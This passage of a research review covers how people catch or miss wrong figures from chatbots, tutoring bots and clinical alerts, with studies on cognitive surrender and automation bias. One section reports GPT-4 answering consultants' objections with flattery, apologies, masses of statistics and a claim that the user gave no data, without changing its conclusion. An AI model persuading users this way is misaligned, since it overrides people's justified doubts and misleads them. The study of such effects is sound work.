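|---|---|
| none | 45.8% |
| available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

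Correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14 (15 in Shaw and Nave's summary).

### How much harm the wrong answers did

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny, and they count every wrong answer that people followed as an instance of it. This count is too high because some people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Someone can think through the bat-and-ball problem, arrive at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then get the same answer from the chatbot. There must have been many such people, since those without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong.

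People also chose when to consult the chatbot, perhaps mostly on questions they found hard. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had a chatbot and which of its answers were wrong, so the fall in accuracy is a more reliable measure of harm because it doesn't depend on when people chose to consult it.

A rough calculation shows how often the chatbot misled the people who followed it. Assume that it affected only people who consulted it, which seems reasonable because people in the second experiment who consulted it once or never did about as well as they would have without it. The whole 14-point fall in accuracy then comes from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, so accuracy on those questions must have fallen by about 27 points. Of every 100 wrong answers the chatbot gave them, people followed about 80. Without the chatbot, they would have been right in about 27 of those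 80 cases and wrong in the other 53.

That is still a lot of harm, because at most about 47 of the 100 would have been right without the chatbot. People who could have solved the problem themselves therefore gave up the right answer more than half the time.

People rejected right answers even less often, only 7% of the time, although these should have looked odd to anyone who was thinking of 10 cents. By the same calculation, about 46 of every 100 right answers people asked for corrected a mistake they would otherwise have made. The chatbot's explanation may have persuaded them, since 5 cents is easy to confirm once someone has set out the sum, or they may have accepted whatever the chatbot told them. At least some of them were checking, because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

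### Time limits, rewards and confidence

In the second experiment, 485 people answered the questions with a chatbot available on all but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, 450 people did the same without a time limit. About half of these earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answer after asking for it:

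| Conditions | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 28% | 33% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 42% | 8% |

With 30 seconds per question, people rejected right answers at least as often as wrong ones, though some apparent rejections may have come from people who ran out of time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did make them worse at solving the problems, and accuracy on the question without a chatbot fell from 47% to 33%.

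For people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, its accuracy affected their scores far more than the time limit did. Even with 30 seconds, they got 71% of questions right when the chatbot was right, compared with 47% for people working alone with unlimited time. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 12% right.

With a reward and feedback, people rejected twice as many wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But everyone who got the reward also got the feedback, so we can't tell which made the difference. Feedback alone could easily have caused the improvement, because people who follow the chatbot and immediately learn that its answer was wrong have a good reason to check the next one.

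Rejecting more wrong answers did not reduce the harm that wrong answers caused. Reward and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on the question without a chatbot, and from 31% to 46% on questions where the chatbot was wrong. Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without reward and feedback and by about 19 with them, though the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. People probably rejected more wrong answers partly because they had become better at the problems and more often had a right answer of their own.

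The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Even so, an answer they rated ten points higher had about 22% higher odds of being right.

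Trust in AI most consistently predicted who would follow a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire had about three and a half times the odds of following one. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter the odds of doing so. In the second experiment, trust again predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but the reasoning score did not.

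### A believable figure for an unfamiliar quantity

People could have answered the reflection questions correctly by thinking harder, but that doesn't help with a fact they have never learned, such as how much luggage fits in a particular car.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine that they ran a delivery service and to choose the better SUV in each of five pairs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and 51 used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, the most advanced model that OpenAI offered to outside developers when the experiment took place in spring 2023. The tool answered in plain text without links to sources.

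GPT-3.5 usually handled the first four pairs well. People who used it chose the right car 95% of the time, about as often as people with the search engine (92%), and took roughly half as long. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose it because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made the 4Runner look like the smaller of the two cars when it was the roomier one. On this pair, 47% of people using GPT-3.5 chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

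The gap between 47% and 93% shows how much harm the error did, but not how well people spot errors, because the search engine led people to pages with the right figures. The records of what people typed are better evidence of that. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer to 27 of its 51 users, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them reworded the question or asked again about either car. The other 24 received accurate answers and chose correctly.

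Those 24 escaped the error because of how they asked, not because they doubted an answer. Among people who made a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted the whole question into the search box, while most of those who got a right answer had put it in their own words. All 11 people who made four or more queries got right answers.

None of this is surprising if people had little idea of the right figure. Folding down the seats of a large SUV roughly doubles its cargo space, so the wrong figure was probably about half the true one. For an unfamiliar quantity, the detection model gives a 9% chance of noticing an error of that size. At that rate, two or three of the 27 would be expected to notice, and chance could explain why nobody did. The wrong number was also a real measurement of the same car, so even somebody who remembered the manufacturer's figures might have recognised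 it and thought it was correct.

At the end, people rated how reliable their results had been, and the two groups gave almost the same ratings, mostly four or five out of five. People's choices are stronger evidence that they missed the error, because the ratings covered all five pairs and nearly half of the GPT-3.5 users had seen no wrong answer on the fifth.

Like the reflection questions, this experiment used a believable error. Neither tested how people react when a chatbot gives an obviously absurd number, as the rigged calculator did with the grandmother's age.

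### Marking uncertain figures in colour

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether people would check a figure if the tool marked it as doubtful. A language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text it writes, and the tool showed a measurement in red when the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. The researchers switched to an older model, GPT-3, because OpenAI did not make these probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

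The 120 participants compared three pairs of cars. One group saw unlikely measurements in red and likely ones in green, another saw the red but not the green, and a third saw plain text. The third pair again included the 4Runner. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about this pair, so anyone who asked about it a second time would get the right figures.

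On the third pair, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The difference between the two coloured versions could be due to chance.

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, the follow-up rates were as follows:

| Display | Second pair (answer usually right) | Third pair (answer usually wrong) |
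|---|---|---|
| plain text | at most 2 of 19 | at most 2 of 19 |
| coloured | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People who saw the colours asked again a little more often when the answer was right and much more often when it was wrong, so the marking helped them doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones. Still, about half did not ask again about the third pair, although a second query would have taken only a few seconds.

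The experiment favoured colour marking because the model's low probabilities coincided with its errors and a second query always drew on the correct measurements. In ordinary use, a chatbot may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when Jenkin asked again about the deposit limit. Colour marking might not have flagged that figure either, because the old £85,000 limit appeared in so many documents that a model could well give it a high probability. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that a model's probabilities do not necessarily match how often it is right, and that later training on people's preferences can make the match worse.

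### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who has no idea how much fits in a 4Runner can also decline to judge the figure. This is often the right response, because plausibility checks on unfamiliar quantities are so unreliable.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how a chatbot affects whether people answer a question or admit that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six hard questions about films, and people could always leave a question blank or say that they did not know. The questions were about visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and none asked for a number. The researchers chose details that written texts rarely mention so that the chatbot, which ran on Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

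In one experiment with 310 people, those without the chatbot declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In the other four experiments, when no money was at stake, the chatbot reduced the share of questions declined from 17–36% to 1–6%. It made no difference whether people had to ask for the chatbot's answer or saw it automatically.

Without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the chatbot, so the chatbot must have led some of them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

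In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, which showed a reminder of the payments with every question, people with the chatbot declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2% without payments. People without the chatbot declined 41%. At those rates, someone with the chatbot would lose about 6 cents per question on average and someone without it about half a cent, so both would have done better by leaving every question blank.

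Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and whether it is sensible to rely on a source depends on what a person can know at the time. Many people have found chatbots good at questions about popular films. The students who trusted the rigged calculator had a similar excuse. The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, since at least some people must have had good grounds for their own answer.

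Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect in any subject where AI readily gives a confident answer. They may be right, but their questions were not numerical. A wrong number, unlike a wrong colour, can be so far off that even someone with only a vague idea of the right one will reject it. The results seem more likely to carry over to believable wrong numbers, such as the one for the 4Runner's cargo space.

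### Learners who rarely caught a chatbot's mistakes

People who use a chatbot to study a subject find its mistakes particularly hard to notice, because noticing them requires the knowledge they are trying to gain.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) set up an online lesson in introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make certain factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main figures. The 177 participants, who included college students and older adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, use an online textbook or search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

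On average, participants had about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. The researchers describe the setting as quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it. We can estimate how many from the practice problems. Suppose that people who noticed an error, or were unaffected by it for another reason, did as well as the group without errors, and that everyone else got the problem wrong. Then about 45% must have avoided being misled to produce the observed accuracy. The share would be lower if some people who were misled still got the problem right, so it was probably between 15% and 45%. This range is not quite a detection rate for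 numerical claims, since an error about statistics can concern a rule or a definition.

Tiffany Li told Stevens News that if participants saw no conflict between the chatbot's reply and what they knew, they felt no need to look further. They used plausibility to decide whether to verify an answer. This saves experts effort, but it means that beginners never look up the errors they are least able to recognise, even with the textbook open beside the chatbot.

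Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. People who trusted it less reported its errors more often, while people with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English reported fewer. The errors lowered practice scores most among people who knew little about the subject beforehand and among women. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also cites mental overload and a preference for quick results as reasons learners miss errors, and tests changes to the chatbot itself.

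### Learners who noticed that feedback was wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth received none. The researchers measured improvement by asking the learners the same questions before and after each lesson.

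Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising bad feedback. Even the group whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than the group without feedback, as did the group with accurate feedback. Having seen the questions before cannot explain this, because the group without feedback had seen them too.

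Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems. Learners who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent more time on the task than those who received none, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The researchers did not measure whether learners who noticed more errors also learned more. They also contradict themselves about whether learners found wrong feedback more or less useful than accurate feedback, so the usefulness ratings cannot help test the explanation.

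One likely reason these learners coped so much better than the ones studying statistics is that they saw errors more often. When all the feedback is wrong, a learner has many chances to discover that the source is unreliable, and catching one error is enough to make them doubt the rest. When a single error appears among good replies, the learner has no other errors to alert them.

The group that received wrong feedback half the time fits this explanation. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant improvement for it, although it received more correct information than the group whose feedback was always wrong. Mixed feedback may be the hardest to use because it is right often enough to keep people's trust while still misleading them. But chance may explain why the gain was significant in one group and not in the other, so this needs a direct test.

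The learners also differed in what they could compare the reply with. Learners who get feedback have already attempted the problem, so they have an answer and some idea of how they reached it. If the feedback contradicts a step they are sure of, the conflict is easy to notice. People who ask a chatbot to explain a new concept in statistics may have nothing to compare its explanation with.

The two studies also measured different things. In the statistics lesson, people could earn a bonus by identifying a particular reply as wrong. In the mathematics study, they rated how accurate the feedback had been. Someone can sense that a source is poor without knowing which statements are false, so the lower ratings do not mean that learners caught most of the individual errors.

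### Children and a robot that got sums wrong

Even young children can catch a machine's mistakes when they know the subject well enough. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues (2024) took a humanoid robot called Pepper into a primary school, where it used ChatGPT to answer maths questions. Most of the 77 pupils, who were in Years 3 to 5 (about seven to ten years old in England), could tell the robot's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of year group.

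Pupils who answered the mathematics questions correctly themselves were better at identifying the robot's mistakes. Many of them were probably comparing the robot's answer with their own, not just judging whether it was plausible. Pupils are less likely to have a correct answer of their own when the sums are harder, as they were for the older pupils in New Zealand who had to put back a missing decimal point.

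## Automation bias among pilots, clinicians and other trained users

The pupils who were best at spotting the robot's wrong sums could do the sums themselves. Trained professionals should have the same advantage when they check the systems they use at work. Experiments with pilots, doctors and students close to qualifying show that training helps, sometimes a great deal, but that many people who know enough to reject a wrong answer still follow it.

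### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, such as an alert that a safe medicine is dangerous. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no prompt, as when a doctor signs a prescription for a harmful dose that the prescribing software didn't flag.

Chatbot users can make both commission and omission errors. Someone who overpays for a repair because a chatbot wrongly called the price normal has made a commission error. A saver who mentions a £25,000 ISA allowance and assumes the figure is right because the chatbot didn't correct it has made an omission error. Plausibility checks work better against commission errors, because in an omission error the chatbot gives no wrong answer for the user to question.

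### Flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 student volunteers a simulated flight task. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The other half had only the flight instruments, and they did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer had far lower response rates than those without it.

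*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people's performance on the same simulator events with and without an automated aid, and concludes that the aid, not carelessness, caused them to miss events (omission errors). The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail, so its overall value depends on how often it fails.

Qualified pilots make these errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on simulated flights by pilots used to "glass cockpits", which have computer displays in place of dials. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. People may therefore sincerely believe they checked a number when they did not.

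### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about harmful doses and combinations of medicines. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the warnings are wrong. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for that patient.

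For three patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it flagged a safe medicine and ignored the dangerous one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a standard drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. The table shows how often students made each error:

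| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49% | 7% |
| correct | 8% | 5% |
| wrong | 78% | 64% |

When alerts were wrong, students missed far more dangers than they did without alerts, and they withheld a medicine the patient needed in almost two out of three cases. Many of those who overrode a wrong alert mentioned the drug reference, which suggests they had looked the medicine up instead of judging whether the alert sounded plausible.

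Some of the dangerous prescriptions were wrong doses, the kind of error that a plausibility check might catch. Students missed 9 wrong doses when the alerts were correct, 55 when there were no alerts and 72 when the alerts were wrong. The number of wrong drugs they missed rose much more, from 57 with no alerts to 116 with wrong ones. The increase for doses may have been smaller because students find it easier to question a number without help, or because they were already missing most of the wrong doses.

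The patients were fictional, so mistakes had no consequences, and few of the students had any training in such systems. Experienced prescribers might do better.

### Wrong scores and percentages in medical imaging

Radiologists score mammograms with a BI-RADS category, which in its basic form runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (probable cancer). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

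*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false alarms affect readers. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which marked aneurysms that did not exist.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer as a percentage. Some versions gave a wrong estimate, 33 to 80 percentage points away from the one that fitted the case. Trainees had to classify each case and choose the next step, such as a biopsy or another scan.

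| What readers got right | AI output | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram category | right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammogram category | wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Next step in breast cases | right | 77% | – | 91% |
| Next step in breast cases | wrong | 45% | – | 89% |

The results for brain scans were similar. False AI markings reduced the share of scans rated as clear from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. The share stayed at 63% among the most experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

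Experience helped in all three studies, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The advanced trainees may have done so much better because their reports described the findings in words. A mammogram leaves more doubt about what is there, which means a larger s in the detection model, so a wrong category looks less odd.

The trainees' confidence ratings show that they often sensed a problem with the AI's wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, advanced trainees gave wrong estimates a median rating of 1 and right ones a 5, while early trainees gave them 3 and 4. Yet in 19% of the cases where trainees classified correctly although the AI's estimate was wrong, they chose a next step that followed the AI. They had the right answer but did not act on it, like the good estimators who gave way to Reys's rigged calculator.

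### Doctors given faulty advice by language models

Training in using AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

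Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six patients, but only three had faulty recommendations, so the loss on those three was presumably about twice as large. Use of the recommendations was optional, and only about 70% of the doctors used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

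The largest comparison of doctors with lay people found a more encouraging result for doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw 12 photographs, and an AI system gave the right answer for 10 of them. Some people saw only the system's answer and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation from a language model.

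| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| verdict with a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Many explanations for wrong verdicts relied on vague signs that a layperson could easily believe they saw, such as a mole whose halves do not match.

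Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs, and found that wrong AI answers did not lower their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people may use the AI's explanation to form their opinion. But without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A task that doctors usually get right would better test whether they can resist wrong AI answers.

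Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis, particularly when the answer came with a written explanation. Medical students who did the same task followed wrong advice more often than the doctors did.

Experienced people may also gain less from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of that gain.

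### Why trained people miss errors

Checking takes effort, which people can avoid by relying on an aid. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people who looked at less of the available information followed more wrong recommendations. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as an AI output gets harder to verify. However, Lyell and colleagues found that the students in their own study were no more biased when a case contained 17 pieces of information than when it contained six. They also cite experiments in which people looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Saving effort cannot explain this behaviour, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

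Lay users have at least as much reason to save effort as professionals do, because many ask a chatbot to avoid doing the calculation themselves.

People also come to trust a system that has been right before. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build this trust, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate automation makes automation bias more common. Up to a point this trust is rational, because most suspected errors in a reliable system are not errors. Chatbot users also learn from experience, but they seldom find out that an answer was wrong, so their trust may grow even when the chatbot's record does not justify it. Long reliance on AI may also weaken the skills needed to check its answers.

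Divided attention now has less support as an explanation for automation bias. Lyell and colleagues found strong bias in students who had only one task, contrary to what they describe as a common view among researchers that the bias arises only when people juggle several. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no detectable difference, perhaps because their half-finished orders stayed on the screen. Divided attention seems even less likely to explain errors by someone who has asked a chatbot a single question and is reading the answer.

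People who share a task with a colleague or a machine may also feel less responsible for catching errors. If so, two people should each check less than one person alone, and making someone accountable should help. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unflagged problems and to follow wrong directions. This fits the idea, though both crew members may simply have made the same mistake. In the 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful to begin with.

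A lay user usually has no colleague to rely on and personally suffers the consequences of a mistake, so this explanation applies only in the loose sense that the user may leave the checking to the chatbot. The students in the simulator could read their instruments, and the medical students could open a drug reference, but someone who asks a chatbot what a new roof should cost often has only a vague idea of the price to compare with the answer.

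### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Users who notice something odd often ask the chatbot about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of professionals who did this. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the model's replies to questions and objections.

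When a consultant questioned GPT-4's first recommendation, the model tended to defend it with more statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion did not change. After further challenges, they combined claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership with the user. In one reply, it apologised for "the confusion" and suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

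Such replies could undo a successful plausibility check. A user who suspects a figure is too high and gets a page of calculations in response must also judge the calculations, which is harder than judging the figure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

Walsh doesn't say how many consultants dropped a justified doubt, so the study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded than of how often people gave in. Accounts also differ on the study's size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, and the 72 may be the ones who tried to check the model's answers.

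Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. Newer models may well respond differently, and defending one of several reasonable investments is not necessarily a fault. A wrong figure is a clearer case, and asking for its source may work better than expressing general doubt, because it directs the conversation to evidence the user can check elsewhere. It worked better for Jenkin with the outdated deposit limit, but a single exchange is weak evidence.

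### When following the aid is reasonable

Some of the deference that researchers call automation bias may be sensible. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that whether deference is appropriate depends on the quality of the advice and the grounds for accepting it. A person who always follows an aid that is right 95% of the time will repeat all of its errors, but may still be right more often than they would be working alone.

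The prescribing results can be used to estimate how often an aid must be wrong before people do better without it. Per 100 patients, students made about 57 errors of the two kinds with no alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones. If both kinds of error matter equally and students react the same way however often the system fails, the alerts do more harm than good only when they are wrong for more than a third of patients. The break-even point is similar, about 39%, for lay people who saw written explanations in the skin study.

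This defence is weaker for the medical students than for most chatbot users. The students knew that the alerts could be wrong, and they had a better source available and had been told to trust it over the alerts, so following the alerts was not their best policy. A lay user without such a source may have no better option than to follow the chatbot.

The measured size of the bias also depends on what wrong advice is compared with. Wrong alerts raised the share of dangers that students missed by 29 percentage points compared with no alerts, but by 70 points compared with correct alerts. The mammogram study and the trial in Pakistan both compared wrong advice with right advice, so their figures include both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although trainees would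 probably have given some of those answers anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a more direct test with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy compared with no AI.

In a 2009 paper on computerised alerts, Alberdi and colleagues argue that researchers are often too quick to blame "complacency" for errors that may come from the complicated ways people make decisions under uncertainty. For example, an expert who sees an ambiguous shadow on a scan but gets no alert may reasonably become less worried, because the missing alert is some evidence that the shadow is harmless.

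Experts can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors, half of them with access to a language model, diagnosed fictional patients. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors with access must have ignored, or never asked for, a lot of advice that would have helped them.

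## Cases and records from everyday use

Everyday records are good evidence of how people notice wrong numbers but poor evidence of how often they do. When somebody catches an error, there is a correction, a complaint or an incident report, but errors that everyone misses mostly leave no record. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know how many wrong numbers people saw. Some of the best-documented everyday cases involve mistakes made by people rather than machines.

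### A million dollars for every American

In March 2020 Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, ended his presidential campaign after spending about $500 million on it. A Twitter user wrote that he could instead have given each of the 327 million Americans $1 million and still had money left over. McCarthy (2020) reports in *Bad math at MSNBC* that Mara Gay, a member of the New York Times editorial board, brought up the claim on a national news programme. The presenter, Brian Williams, showed the tweet on screen and called it "an incredible way of putting it".

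The correct sum is:

$500,000,000 / 327,000,000 people = about $1.53 each

Giving everyone $1 million would have cost $327 trillion, so the claim was wrong by a factor of about 650,000. In the detection model, even a person whose guesses are typically off by a factor of ten would almost certainly reject it. Gay and Williams presumably never compared the figure with a guess of their own.

The mistake could have come from dividing 500 by 327, which gives a little more than 1, and carrying the word "million" over to get $1 million each with some left over. The millions cancel out, leaving a little more than $1 each. Confusing millions with billions is a different mistake, but in both cases people treat the number word as a label and lose sight of its size. The claim also suited a conversation about wasted money, which may have made it easier to accept.

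According to Snopes' *Could Bloomberg Give Each American $1M with Money He Spent on Ads?*, the tweet was already a few days old when the programme used it. Viewers objected the same night. TV Guide reproduced a tweet by one of them, Helen Kennedy. She knew that $327 million would give everybody one dollar, so a million dollars each had to cost far more. Kennedy admitted she had asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for the exact total, but her first step was a plausibility check that compared the claim with an easier amount and needed no division.

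Williams corrected the claim after the next commercial break, and the programme cut it from later broadcasts that night. Nobody knows how many viewers had believed it, because those who did had no reason to write in.

### The kitchenware study

A tenfold error in 2024 lasted much longer. In September the journal Chemosphere published a study of flame retardants in black plastic products by Toxic-Free Future, an American campaign group. The researchers estimated that a person using contaminated kitchen utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of a flame retardant called BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, an amount unlikely to harm health, which is 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 60 kilograms, the comparison went wrong:

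| | 60 × 7,000 | Intake as a share of the reference dose |
|---|---|---|
| Printed | 42,000 | 83% |
| Correct | 420,000 | 8% |

Newspapers told readers to throw out their spatulas. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University in Montreal, found the mistake because readers had asked whether they should. In McGill's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, he writes that the word "harmful" "begs for numbers", then compares the estimated intake with the reference dose, which meant checking the multiplication. There is no sign that the figure had looked odd to him before he checked it.

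New Zealand's food safety agency also spotted the error and contacted the journal, according to RNZ's *Error in viral black plastic spatula study results in ten-fold overestimation* (2024). According to a reader's comment on the statistics blog post *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024), a YouTuber had seen the error by 29 November and emailed the researchers but got no reply. The YouTuber was not confident of being right. Schwarcz's column appeared on 6 December, and the journal posted a correction on 15 December.

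By then the error had survived peer review and two months of press coverage, although anyone who could multiply six by seven could have found it by counting zeros. One possible reason, reported in Hackaday's *Human civilization and the black plastic kitchen utensils panic* (2024), is that the researchers worked in nanograms, when micrograms would have removed three zeros from every figure. In micrograms the calculation is 60 times 7, and an answer of 42 looks wrong at once. Readers could also have noticed that 42,000 is only six times 7,000, so the printed limit was right for a body weight of six kilograms, which is that of a baby.

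But few people would have reason to try either check. Hardly anyone can judge whether an amount of flame retardant in nanograms is plausible, and an intake at 83% of a limit is alarming but believable. A tenfold error in the middle of a calculation can still give a believable final figure.

Bill Bottenberg, a physical chemist quoted in the blog post, intuitively doubted that much of the chemical would pass into water at cooking temperatures, though he thought hot oil might be different. He kept the utensils while thinking it over. His doubt was about the chemistry, so it would not have led anyone to check the multiplication.

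According to the blog post, far fewer outlets covered the correction than the mistake, and a New York Times article updated on 17 December still left the correction out. Megan Liu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* that the group had only meant the figure to put the measurements in context. The group stood by its conclusions.

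### Tenfold errors in medicine doses

Hospitals record their mistakes more systematically than broadcasters do. A misplaced decimal point in a dose is a well-known danger, especially for children. For *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, Tse and Tuthill (2020) asked paediatricians and hospital pharmacists to report every dose for a child under 16 that was at least ten times too large or too small. Between July 2017 and June 2019 they received 50 reports, or at least one error for every 3,797 admissions. Forty-three were overdoses. Staff stopped 30 of the 50 errors before the child received the medicine. Of the other 20 children, five suffered temporary harm, including one who needed intensive care, and all five recovered.

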